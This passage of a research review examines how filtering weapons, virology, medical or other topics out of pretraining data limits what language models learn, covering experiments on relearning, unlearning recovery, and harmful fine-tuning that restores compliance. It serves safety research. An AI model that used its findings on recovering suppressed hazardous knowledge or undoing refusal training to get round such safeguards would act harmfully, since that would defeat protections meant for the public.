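Shortcuts can't fully explain the high scores on the 405 dropped questions. Removing virology from the models' training with the strong filter lowered the score from 73% to 49%, which would not have happened if the models had relied only on the length and wording of the options. A model that knows some virology can probably reject an option that is false whatever the question is. Some of the dropped questions therefore likely tested knowledge, and the stricter set may contain too few of the easier facts.

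Scores can also rise without any new knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the weapons-related papers with incorrect facts, then mixed the results into the annealing text. They hoped this would suppress the topic further, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. Incorrect facts should not teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect the biology-like text made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

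Something similar may explain why the filtered models kept about half of their above-chance score on multiple-choice questions but almost none on the cloze test. Annealing raised the unfiltered model's multiple-choice score from 38% to 43% but left its cloze score at 36%. The annealing text included many exam-style questions, so annealing may have taught the model more about comparing options than about pathogens. A filtered model would still have that skill, along with enough general biology to rule out some wrong options.

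Filtering might also have lowered scores simply by leaving the model with less exam-style text to learn from. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, none of which the keyword list flagged. Both models improved by about two points on the stricter questions, and the gap between them stayed at nearly ten points.

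The cloze test may overstate the loss. Even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, so a filtered model could retain some knowledge that the test doesn't detect. A model that knew more to begin with would give a clearer measurement. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is similar in size but had much more training, scores 46% on the cloze test and 65% on the stricter multiple-choice questions.

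### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues removed documents on a broader topic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labeled documents to compare classifiers on, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A version of the model without the usual refusals produced the harmful examples by answering dangerous WMDP questions, and the ordinary model produced the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU.

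They tried six kinds of classifier and compared all but one, a simple search for the names of dangerous items, by F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given instructions describing what to flag, had the best score, 0.96, but running it on an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much. They instead used a much smaller model they had trained for the task, which scored 0.94.

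A classifier that scored well on these examples did not always filter well. When Chen and colleagues combined the small classifier with one based on instructions, the filtered model did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered model. They suggest that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones, and that instructions may be a poor way to convey what counts as harmful.

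With the small classifier alone and a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The original score was 8.7 points above chance, so this drop of 2.9 points is a loss of 33%, or 9% without the correction for guessing. Performance did not drop significantly on any of the harmless tests, which covered prose, code, mathematics, MMLU, and the chemistry and biology parts of MMLU, though the mathematics results were noisy. More aggressive filters lowered performance mostly in chemistry and biology.

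After filtering, the model kept two thirds of its above-chance score, probably partly because Chen and colleagues chose a threshold that preserved scores on the harmless tests but let some relevant documents through. General chemistry and biology, which they deliberately kept, also help with some weapons questions.

Some of the score that remains after filtering may not reflect knowledge of weapons. Chen and colleagues do not mention removing questions that can be answered from clues in the answer options. If a model with no knowledge of the topic could score 28% by using such clues, the unfiltered model's knowledge would account for 5.7 points of its score, and the 2.9 points lost to filtering would be 51% of that.

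On multiple-choice questions, the 33% loss in Anthropic's experiment falls within the range in Deep Ignorance, where the loss was 28% to 50% depending on the filter. The results cannot be compared more closely because the two experiments removed different topics with different filters, and Chen and colleagues do not state how much text they removed or the size of their model beyond calling it medium.

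Partial loss also occurs outside weapons topics and multiple-choice tests. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model without text on the programming language Rust. It still predicted 52% of Rust terms correctly, compared with 76% for a model trained on the unfiltered data, presumably because it had learned from other programming languages.

### Whether larger models lose more

Deep Ignorance covers only one model size. The clearest comparison across sizes comes from protein language models, which predict the amino acids in a protein instead of the words in a text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares models trained with and without viral proteins and their close relatives, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. From 35 million parameters upward, removing these proteins made the models worse at predicting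 viral proteins but not other proteins, and the decline was generally greater in larger models.

A larger protein model has probably learned more from training on viral proteins, so it could lose more when they are removed. The same could be true of language models, but a larger language model may also be better at learning about a topic from passing mentions in other documents. A web corpus contains many such mentions, whereas removing a protein's relatives from a database leaves little comparable information.

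### Missing knowledge and remaining ability

A model may fail to answer a question because it never learned the fact or because it can't reason about the subject. To separate these causes, O'Brien and colleagues made a new test from the abstracts of 1,000 weapons-related papers. For each abstract, they instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write a multiple-choice question that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but easy with it.

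The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts. In a summary of the work, O'Brien and colleagues report that these models scored almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but left most of the models' ability to find an answer in a technical passage. The small remaining gap may mean that prior knowledge of the subject makes such a passage easier to use.

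A filtered model with access to a search engine could therefore look up much of what it doesn't know. O'Brien and colleagues note that the user could run the same search without the model, which limits how much the model would add. They also suggest that a developer could give trusted users a filtered model connected to a database of restricted material, and withhold the database from everyone else.

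The researchers also checked whether the filtered models had knowledge that the ordinary tests missed. They gave the models 16 solved questions as examples and, separately, searched for a string of characters that would prompt correct answers. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one, especially on the cloze test.

A harder test trained the filtered models further on 305 million tokens of the weapons-related papers. Their scores rose but remained noticeably below those of the unfiltered model. By contrast, a model that had learned the topic and then undergone unlearning, which suppresses knowledge after training, returned to the unfiltered level after a small amount of the same training. If filtering had only suppressed the knowledge, the filtered models should have recovered just as quickly.

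Recovery can look much faster when measured by loss. *DETER* (2026) trained models without medical text and then gave them medical papers. At the largest size tested, the filtered model matched the unfiltered model's loss on such papers after only about 100,000 tokens. That is roughly the length of a novel, far too short to contain everything the unfiltered model had learned about medicine, so the filtered model probably learned mostly the vocabulary and style of medical papers.

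Filtering seems to work less well against habits, such as complying with harmful requests, than against facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another research group, one of which had trained on data without toxic and harmful text. Further training on harmful examples made both models comply with harmful requests, and the filtered model was only slightly more resistant. It was also more likely to comply after seeing examples of compliance in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that answering a virology question requires precise information found in only a small part of the corpus, whereas trying to comply with a harmful request requires no such information.

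## What a model still learns about a topic from the rest of its data

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* kept about half of their above-chance score on multiple-choice questions about dangerous pathogens. Some of that knowledge may have come from documents the filter missed, and some from documents about other subjects. These sources are hard to tell apart in a web corpus because nobody can check hundreds of millions of documents for passing mentions of a topic. Marosi and Antal mostly avoided this problem by studying narrow skills whose examples a program can find exactly, such as getting out of check in chess. If a model trains on none of those examples and still has part of the skill, it must have learned that part from the rest of its data.

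### Target thinning

Marosi and Antal's method, target thinning, keeps all the text but ignores the prediction error on most of the tokens that are examples of a skill. The model isn't trained to predict those tokens, but it still uses them as context for predicting later ones. The fraction of examples the model is still trained to predict is $f$, so a model is fully taught at $f = 1$ and untaught at $f = 0$.

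For chess, the researchers trained models on records of online games, with one token per move. A player whose king is under attack has to end the attack on the next move, by moving the king, capturing the attacker or blocking its path. A king is under attack on about 7% of boards. The researchers scored this skill by dividing the probability the model gives to legal escapes by the total probability it gives to legal escapes and moves that leave the king under attack.

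The researchers compared models at equal background loss, which is the prediction error on all held-out moves outside the thinned class. Larger models and models trained for longer predict every kind of move better, so comparing models at different stages would mix the effect of the missing examples with the effect of general progress. Background loss works well for this purpose because, for fully taught models of many sizes, it predicted the score on a skill with a typical error of less than one percentage point.

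Models trained on only 10% of the in-check examples reached a given score only after their background loss had fallen 0.29 to 0.49 nats further than it had to for a model trained on all of them. This delay hardly changed between 9.7 million and 3 billion parameters. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen moves caused no delay. Filtering out whole documents, in this case games that contained a check, caused 78% to 87% of the delay that came from ignoring individual in-check examples, when both methods left the same share of examples.

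### Corpus support

Marosi and Antal derive a formula for how much a model loses when it trains on only some of a skill's examples. They assume that a model facing a check predicts the moves that followed similar positions in training, weighted by how often they occurred. Some of those positions were also checks, and these count with weight $f$. The rest of the corpus counts with a weight $t$, called the corpus support, which measures its contribution in units of what the skill's own examples add. Players in check always make a legal reply, so any probability on illegal moves must come from the rest of the corpus. It follows that the odds of a legal escape rise in a straight line as $f$ increases:

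$$\text{odds}(f) = f \cdot \text{odds}(1) + (1 - f) \cdot \text{odds}(0)$$

Odds are the probability of a legal escape divided by the probability of an unsafe move, so 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. In terms of the natural logarithm of the odds, the same relation is

$$\text{change in log odds} = \ln\left(\frac{f + t}{1 + t}\right), \qquad \text{where} \quad \frac{t}{1+t} = \frac{\text{odds}(0)}{\text{odds}(1)}$$

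The value of $t$ comes from one fully taught model and one untaught model. The formula then predicts the score of every partly taught model.

Suppose a fully taught model gives legal escapes a probability of 95% in some position, which is odds of 19 to 1. If $t$ is 0.15, an untaught model gives them odds of 19 × 0.15/1.15, or about 2.5 to 1, which is a probability of 71%. If $t$ is 0.015, the odds are 19 × 0.015/1.015, or about 0.28 to 1, which is 22%.

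| Share of examples kept | Probability if $t$ = 0.15 | Probability if $t$ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 91% | 91% |
| 10% | 81% | 68% |
| 3% | 75% | 46% |
| None | 71% | 22% |

Corpus support hardly matters while the model keeps half of the examples, but it decides the result once nearly all of them are gone.

In the chess models, $t$ fell from about 0.15 at a background loss of 2.8 nats to about 0.015 at 1.85 nats, so the gap between taught and untaught models widened with training. Over this range, the untaught models' odds of a legal escape still grew about 1.5-fold, while those of the fully taught models grew fivefold. At a given background loss, $t$ did not depend on model size, but larger models usually reach a lower loss. Marosi and Antal argue that this explains why filtering had a greater effect on larger models in Rathi and Radford's medicine experiment.

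The percentages in the table are for a single position. A score over many positions changes less, because the model is already nearly certain in some of them, where a shift in the odds barely changes the probability. In chess, the log odds of the overall score moved only 55% to 67% as far as the formula gives for one position. If they moved 60% as far, the untaught model in the example would score about 85% overall instead of 71%, or about 60% instead of 22%.

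With this pooling included, the formula worked very well for chess. Across 15 partly taught models with 9.7 million parameters, its typical error was 0.039 in log odds, or at most about one percentage point of probability. A version that ignored corpus support had an error of 0.92. However, these predictions use one value of $t$ for every position. The derivation implies that a separate value for each position should work at least as well, but using separate values raised the error to 0.20. The formula may therefore describe the average better than it explains individual predictions.

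The formula also fitted other skills less well. Marosi and Antal tested it on two skills in the board game Othello, two in strings that describe molecules, one in sequences of nested brackets, and subject–verb agreement in web text. The error was 1.7 for the brackets and between 0.26 and 0.80 for the other five. An error of 1.7 is the difference between a probability of 50% and one of 85%. Refitting the formula at each background loss reduced the errors to between 0.10 and 0.42, but refitting requires results from the partly taught models, so the formula is no longer making an independent prediction.

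### What untaught models can do

An untaught chess model still reads replies to check in its games and might learn from them. To rule this out, Marosi and Antal also trained models only on the 9% of games with no checks. They then tested these models on the first check in unseen games.

The models ranked the legal replies almost as well as fully taught models did. Their most likely legal reply was the one the player chose in 65% to 68% of positions, compared with 68% to 71% for fully taught models. A random choice among the legal replies would match the player 29% of the time. But the models assigned only about half of the total probability to legal replies, while fully taught models assigned 85% to 91%.

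The rule that a player must answer a check accounted for most of what the untaught models lacked. An untaught model with 64 million parameters put 48% of its probability on moves that would be legal only if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for a fully taught model. When the researchers restored the missing training signal, the first million tokens moved about a third of the total probability away from these moves. The model's ranking of the legal replies stayed the same because it had already learned that ranking from ordinary play.

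A stricter test used pairs of positions and the same two moves in each pair. Only one move was legal in the first position and only the other was legal in the second, so a model that always preferred the same move would get one position wrong. The models trained without checks preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs at 9.7 million parameters and 78% at 163 million. Fully taught models did so in 93% to 97% of pairs.

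The results for molecules look very different. SMILES notation describes a molecule as a string of characters. It marks a ring by putting the same digit after the two atoms that join, so "C1CCCCC1" is a ring of six carbon atoms. A model trained without ring-closure examples gave the correct closing digit an average probability of 0.04% and put 74% of its probability on another atom instead.

However, two training steps with the examples restored raised the probability of the correct digit to 0.36. The model was probably already tracking which rings were open, because it needed to do so to read the strings correctly, but it had not been trained to write the digit that closes one. In chess, the moves that answer a check are ordinary moves that a model also learns to make in other positions. A model that scores near zero on a topic may therefore have already learned much that is relevant to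 it.

Support for a skill comes disproportionately from closely related examples. Removing the training signal from positions where a careless move would expose the king lowered corpus support for answering checks by 63%. Removing a random 29% of positions lowered it by 33%, and removing a random 16% lowered it by 19%.

Even examples of the same skill can cover too little of it to improve the rest. In chess, a check by a knight cannot be blocked, so replies to knight checks include no examples of blocking. After the researchers trained a model on 3,072 of these replies, the probability it gave to legal replies rose from 57% to 90% on other knight checks. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, that probability fell from 39% to 35%, and training on ordinary moves had the same effect in those positions.

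### Capitals and whole topics in web text

To test factual knowledge, Marosi and Antal trained 7-billion-parameter models on web text. They removed the training signal from capital cities that appeared within 128 tokens after the name of their country, but left the text readable. They scored the models by the probability they gave to the correct capital among 102 possible answers.

For models that kept 30% of these examples, the formula predicted the log odds with a typical error of 0.14, less than half the 0.31 difference between two runs of the experiment with different random starting points. Without corpus support, the error was 0.61. The formula therefore works for at least one kind of fact, although the researchers tested only one value of $f$, and even the fully taught models scored only 33% and 39% at the end.

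They also filtered out whole documents on astronomy, the programming language Rust, and Chinese. A program marked documents as astronomy by their vocabulary, as Rust by syntax found only in that language, and as Chinese by their share of Chinese characters. The filter removed every marked document from the training data, except that the largest model's data kept 3% of the marked Rust documents. The researchers then measured how often each model's top prediction was correct on words and symbols that require knowledge of the topic.

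| Topic | Share of training text | Parameters | Filtered model | Unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 0.53% | 20 million | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| Astronomy | 0.53% | 300 million | 33.4% | 45.9% |
| Rust | 0.22% | 20 million | 38.8% | 58.9% |
| Rust | 0.22% | 300 million | 45.3% | 69.9% |
| Rust (3% kept) | 0.22% | 7 billion | 51.7% | 76.4% |
| Chinese | 0.15% | 20 million | 26.7% | 33.0% |
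| Chinese | 0.15% | 300 million | 34.1% | 42.7% |

The filtered models were 65% to 81% as accurate as the unfiltered ones. A model can guess some of these words from the surrounding text, and there is no known score for a model with no knowledge of the topic, so these percentages don't measure how much knowledge the filtered models kept. The Chinese result may also reflect incomplete filtering, since a document with only a few Chinese characters could pass.

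The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was wider at 300 million parameters than at 20 million for all three topics. Astronomy made up more than twice as much of the corpus as Rust, but removing it lowered accuracy half as much. Filtering one of the topics barely affected how soon models learned the other two.

### What relearning shows

If a model has already learned most of what a skill requires, it should need few examples to learn the rest. Marosi and Antal measured this by restoring the missing data partway through training. They compared how much text a model then needed to reach a given level with how much a model trained on unfiltered data had needed from the start.

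The 7-billion-parameter model closed half of its gap on Rust after training on 9.4 million tokens of unfiltered text, which is 2.1% of the 450 million tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Only about 21,000 of the 9.4 million tokens were Rust.

But the filtered model had already seen about 259,000 tokens of Rust that the filter left in. Counting those tokens raises the share to 28%. The leftover text can't be the whole explanation, because models of 20 million to 300 million parameters that had trained on no marked documents also relearned quickly. Eleven of twelve closed half the gap with only 1.9% to 7.5% as many tokens on the topic as an unfiltered model had needed.

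The ability to write Rust came back much more slowly than the ability to predict Rust terms. The researchers asked the 7-billion-parameter models to write 212 short functions, ten times each. The filtered model's code compiled in 18% of attempts and the unfiltered model's in 45%. After 40 million tokens, the filtered model had closed three quarters of the gap in predicting Rust terms, but after 63 million its code still compiled only 17% of the time. Its code reached 37% only after 500 million tokens. Much of the early recovery was probably in vocabulary and common phrases.

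#### A control with scrambled answers

A trained network might learn anything faster than a new one. To test this, the researchers invented a chess rule as hard to learn as the real one. They replaced every reply to check with another move according to a fixed scheme, so the correct answer was consistent but unrelated to escaping check. New models needed almost the same amount of text to learn either rule.

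At their most advanced stage, untaught models needed 0.10% to 0.78% as much text as a new model to learn the real rule, or 3.1% to 7.5% counting some preparatory steps that contained none of the missing examples. The scrambled rule took 2.4 to 16 times as much text as the real one.

General training still accounts for some of the reduction in text. One of the small models needed about 10% of the text a new model would need to learn the scrambled rule, and 0.8% for the real rule. General training had reduced the text needed to learn even an arbitrary rule by a factor of about ten, and what the model had learned about chess reduced it for the real rule by a further factor of about thirteen.

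Capitals showed the same pattern. Starting from the last checkpoint, the 7-billion-parameter models relearned the real capitals with 1.1% and 1.8% of the text they would have needed if trained from scratch. From that checkpoint, learning false capitals, with each country given another country's capital, took 12 times as much text as learning the real ones. For a new model, it took only 1.3 times as much. The advantage appeared late in training. Starting from the three earliest checkpoints, the models did not reach the required level even with more than a third of the text needed from scratch.

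#### What predicts the cost

An untaught model's score on a skill is a poor predictor of how fast it will learn that skill. Among models that scored close to zero progress, the score correctly predicted which of two models would need more training to relearn the skill in only 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. The performance of a taught model with the same background loss was a better predictor, ordering 85% of the pairs correctly. For each unit of log odds by which that performance exceeded the required level, the training needed fell about tenfold in chess and web text, and about fourfold for molecules.

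Models that have never learned a skill need more text to learn it than models that learned it and then had it suppressed need to recover it. In chess, they needed 5 to 20 times as much when both started from the same score. One common unlearning method trains a model to make worse predictions on the skill. Models suppressed this way recovered without any relevant examples, scoring above 80% within 12 steps of training on other moves, while the scores of untaught models barely changed.

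These results seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models did not catch up after further training on about 300 million tokens. Marosi and Antal point out that this was only 0.055% as much text as those models had already been trained on, whereas the figure for their Rust model was up to 13%. Their largest models were also trained on little text for their size, less than 4 billion tokens compared with 550 billion in *Deep Ignorance*. The Rust result comes from one pair of models, and recognizing Rust terms is a much narrower skill than understanding virology.

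### Removing single facts in one language

Researchers can also find out what the rest of the data contributes by removing a fact in one language and leaving it in another. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) started with a 572-million-parameter model that had trained on 187 billion tokens of mostly English text. They then trained it on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, plus some of the earlier data to stop it from forgetting English.

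The researchers chose 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, and made several versions of the Persian text. In one, they removed every sentence that named both the subject and the answer (Einstein and Princeton). In another, they removed every sentence that named the subject at all. For comparison, they removed a similar amount of text at random but kept every sentence about the subjects and answers.

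They tested each model on Persian sentences with five possible answers, including plausible wrong ones. For a person born in Iran, for example, the wrong birthplaces were other large Iranian cities.

| Persian training text | Share of Persian text removed | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None (English model only) | – | 26.0% |
| All of it | 0% | 46.6% |
| Without sentences naming subject and answer | 0.61% | 40.0% |
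| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Without a similar amount of other text | 7.79% | 47.2% |

Random guessing would score 20%, but the English model scored 26% before training on any Persian, so 26% is a more realistic baseline. Relative to this baseline, removing the sentences that named both subject and answer eliminated about a third of the model's gain from the Persian text. Removing all mentions of the subject eliminated about 70% of it. The random removal shows that having less text did not cause the loss.

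Oji and colleagues suspect that models can put a fact together from neighboring sentences. For example, a biography might name Einstein in one sentence and say in the next that he died in Princeton. A filter that looks for explicit statements of a fact can therefore leave most of the evidence in place.

With every Persian mention of the subject removed from the training data, the model's remaining knowledge of it should come mainly from English. The model answered correctly in Persian for 40% of the facts it knew in English and 24% of the facts it didn't. The original English model's figures were almost equal, at 27.5% and 24.1%, so the later model's larger gap probably reflects some transfer between the languages. But the later model still failed in Persian on most of the facts it knew in English.

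Transfer also depended on how common the subject was in the English text. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions hardly transferred. For subjects with 1 million to 10 million mentions, the model correctly answered in Persian 51% of the facts it knew in English, compared with 82% when it had also trained on the Persian sentences. The typical Persian historical or cultural subject appeared only 284 times in English, so for many facts about these subjects, the model had little English knowledge to transfer.

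Persian and English use different scripts and share almost no vocabulary, which may make transfer unusually hard. The model was also small. A much larger model, or one trained on two closely related languages, could retain more knowledge after filtering.

### Whether facts and reasoning depend on different documents

Influence functions estimate the effect of a single document without retraining the model. For a document $x$ and an answer $a$, the estimate is

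$$I(x, a) = g_a^{\top} H^{-1} g_x$$

Here $g_x$ is the gradient of the model's loss on the document, which gives the direction in which training on it would change the parameters, and $g_a$ is the gradient of the loss on the answer. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction, so its inverse gives more weight to directions in which changing the parameters has little effect on that loss. The influence is large when training on the document would make the answer more likely.

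$H$ has too many entries to compute for a large model, so researchers approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). In larger models, the text that influenced an answer was related to it more abstractly, and some influence carried over between languages. But influence almost disappeared when key phrases came in the opposite order from the prompt. A passage that names a country and then its capital might therefore do little for a prompt that names the capital first.

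In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the method to compare factual recall with reasoning. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics problems to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, then estimated how much each of 5 million training documents influenced each answer.

The answer to each factual question depended on a largely separate set of documents. For mathematics, a document that helped with one problem usually helped with others of the same type. Many of the most influential documents demonstrated a method, such as a formula or code for finding the slope of a line. Individual documents also mattered less for mathematics than for facts.

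The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, while the answer to a mathematics question almost never did. If these estimates are right, a model trained without a topic's documents should lack many of its facts but keep most of the ability to reason about it, because documents on other topics demonstrate the same methods. This fits the finding in *Deep Ignorance* that filtered models could still answer questions about pathogens when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. However, Ruis and colleagues tested reasoning only on simple mathematics and examined only a small sample of the training data, so their results may not apply to reasoning in biology or medicine.

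The estimates may also be unreliable. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings it tested. The paper attributes this partly to the approximations and partly to a more basic problem, which is that a change in a model's parameters does not necessarily produce a matching change in its behavior.

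In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked the method by retraining small models without selected facts. Each fact connected two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, and they removed every sentence containing both names. They also removed sentences with only one of the names, unless that name was very common. A model trained on Wikipedia scored 20.5% on the 3,221 facts that its training text supported. Retraining without the removed sentences lowered the score by only 3.2 percentage points.

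That small drop is the net result of larger changes in both directions. The original model answered about 660 of the questions correctly, and the filtered model got 261 of those wrong, or about 40%. It also correctly answered about 160 questions that the original model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing text about Warsaw made the model less likely to give Warsaw as a wrong answer to questions about other capitals. They trained only one model of each kind, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Still, the filtered model correctly answered around 60% of the questions that the original model had got right, even though the main sentences supporting those answers had been removed.

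For the Wikipedia model, 19% of the ten most influential sentences for each fact contained both names, while 66% contained just one. Retraining experiments in *Rewriting History* (2025) also suggest that models learn facts partly from documents that do not mention both names. Replacing some of those documents with ones that mention both improved the models' answers in every case tested.

Facts that appear in many documents are especially hard to trace. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tested attribution methods on invented facts, so the researchers knew which documents stated each one. The methods became less accurate when more documents repeated a fact or when the data included distracting text. A developer using such a method to choose documents for removal would therefore have the most trouble with widely repeated facts.

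## What happens to adjacent sciences

A developer who removes medicine from the training data usually wants the model to keep biology. The filtered model may still get worse at biology, for either of two reasons. One is collateral removal, where the filter also discards biology text, such as a page on cell division that mentions cancer. The other is dependence, where biology requires facts that the model would have learned from medical text, such as what insulin does in the body. A more precise filter can reduce collateral removal but not dependence.

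### How an experiment can tell the two causes apart

Suppose a filter removes all medical text and also, by mistake, a fifth of the biology text. Four models would be enough to separate the effects of the two removals. The losses in this table are invented.

| Model | Medical text | Biology text | Loss on biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | All | All | 2.50 |
| Filtered | None | Four fifths | 2.56 |
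| Filtered without mistakes | None | All | 2.52 |
| Missing biology only | All | Four fifths | 2.54 |

In this example, the filtered model's loss on biology is 0.06 nats higher than the unfiltered model's. Dependence accounts for 0.02 nats, the increase when only medicine is missing, and collateral removal accounts for the other 0.04. In a real experiment, the two parts might not add up to the total, because medical text could partly make up for missing biology text.

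None of the experiments in this section trained all four models, but they come close by filtering more precisely, comparing a narrow filter with a wide one, or using data in which every item already has a reliable label. In most of them, extra training on the remaining text can also hide some of the damage from filtering.

### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Rathi and Radford removed medicine from the training data because they could not afford to train models large enough to know anything about weapons. They meant to keep biology, so they had to decide where to separate it from medicine. Their definition of medicine includes symptoms, treatments, medical devices, the drug industry, human physiology, virology, immunology, neurology and medical genetics. It excludes non-medical biochemistry and genetics, animal behavior, psychology, public health and epidemiology. Much of what a university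 biology department teaches therefore counts as medicine in this experiment.

They trained the models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, because even their largest models did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text. Medical words were scattered throughout this corpus, and only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. A document classifier marked 18% of the documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Document filtering therefore discarded about as much other text as medical text, and it kept all the medical passages in documents mainly about something else.

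One document used to train the classifiers is about growing plants in water instead of soil, and it mentions in passing that salmonella can contaminate fresh vegetables. A token filter can remove the phrase about salmonella and leave the text about gardening.

#### How the token filter works

To filter tokens, the researchers needed examples in which each token was labeled as medical or not. They got these labels from Google's language model Gemma 2 9B, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Each feature tends to be active on one recognizable kind of text. A second language model described the features, and 600 of the features related to medicine.

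A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were far more active on it than usual. The label then spread to neighboring tokens on which any medical feature was active at all. The aim was to catch whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", not just technical words.

Running this procedure on an entire corpus would have cost too much, so Rathi and Radford used it to label a small sample and trained a much smaller classifier on those labels. This classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, which is necessary to distinguish a biological virus from a computer virus. Its F1 score was 0.89 on web documents. The document classifier scored 0.94 on the easier task of classifying whole documents.

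They then tried two ways of filtering the medical tokens. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads the original.

#### The cost to biology

In the most direct comparison, the researchers trained models with 521 million parameters and varied how strict each filter was, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At any given loss on medical text, the models with token filtering had a lower loss on biology papers than the models with document filtering. If two filters lead to the same loss on medical text, the harm caused by biology's dependence on medicine should also be the same, so the extra damage from document filtering probably comes from collateral removal.

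Stricter filters made the models worse at everything, including text unrelated to medicine, which is unsurprising when a filter removes up to half of the tokens. Larger models came closer to predicting medical text poorly while still predicting other text well. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a strict filter removes nearly all of the medical text but only part of everything else, and a large model can learn the other subjects from what is left.

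Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, were capable enough to be tested on exam questions. Before testing them, the researchers trained each one on 122,000 general multiple-choice questions, so that a low score wouldn't just reflect unfamiliarity with the format. The medical tests were MedMCQA, drawn from Indian medical entrance exams; MedQA-USMLE, with questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam; and six medical subjects from MMLU.

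| Test | Document filtering | Token filtering |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | Near chance | Near chance |
| MedQA-USMLE | Near chance | Near chance, and below document filtering |
| Medical subjects in MMLU | Below the unfiltered model | Below document filtering |
| Biology in MMLU | About the same as token filtering | Slightly below the unfiltered model |
| Other sciences in MMLU | No noticeable loss | No noticeable loss |
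| Subjects outside science in MMLU | No noticeable loss | No noticeable loss |

Token filtering removed more medical knowledge than document filtering did, but models trained on the two kinds of filtered data scored about the same in biology. Results on a cloze version of the tests were similar.

The slight fall in biology could have two causes. The token classifier disagreed with the researchers' own labels on about 11% of tokens, so it must have removed some biology. A model without virology or human physiology might also do worse on some biology questions. Rathi and Radford did not train a model missing only the mistakenly removed biology tokens, so the experiment can't show how much each cause contributed.

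#### What the filtered models wrote about medicine

The researchers also trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to hold conversations and asked them health questions that people often search for online. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the answers. After token filtering, the answers were correct 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model's, a range that reflects a difference between the paper's two summaries. They were also three to four times less often relevant or in fluent English. Document filtering had a milder effect.

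Some of the wrong answers show what the models had learned from the remaining text. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models began to write about low temperatures. They had learned the everyday meaning of "cold" but seem to have missed the medical one. A model with loss masking attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying and social media. It had probably learned how articles explain the causes of a problem, and filled in causes from a subject it had been trained on.

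The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general instructions outside medicine, with at most a very slight decline in one run.

#### Keeping refusals to the right subject

A developer may want a filtered model to refuse questions about the removed topic but still answer questions about neighboring subjects. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and refused ordinary questions at no noticeably higher rate. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

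The researchers suspect that a model can recognize a removed topic because the words are unfamiliar. That would also explain why small models trained with token filtering could tell medical text from other text about as well as the unfiltered model, but were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Such a model might learn to refuse all medical questions but have trouble refusing only those about one branch of medicine.

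### Why the slowdown on medical text grows with model size

At 1.8 billion parameters, the compute slowdown on medical text was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. The slowdown is roughly the inverse of the compute ratio.

These figures are easier to picture as model sizes. The researchers gave larger models proportionally more text, so total computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the series had 61 million, so the exact figure may depend on extending the unfiltered models' curve below that size.

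For both kinds of filtering, the slowdown was larger in larger models. This follows from the shape of the curves. Let $C$ be the computation used in training, and suppose that loss on medical text falls as a power of it, with exponent $\alpha$ for unfiltered models and a smaller exponent $\beta$ for filtered ones:

$$L_{\text{unfiltered}} = A\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad L_{\text{filtered}} = B\,C^{-\beta}$$

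To find the slowdown, set the filtered model's loss at $C$ equal to the unfiltered model's loss at some smaller amount $C'$, and solve for the ratio of the two:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

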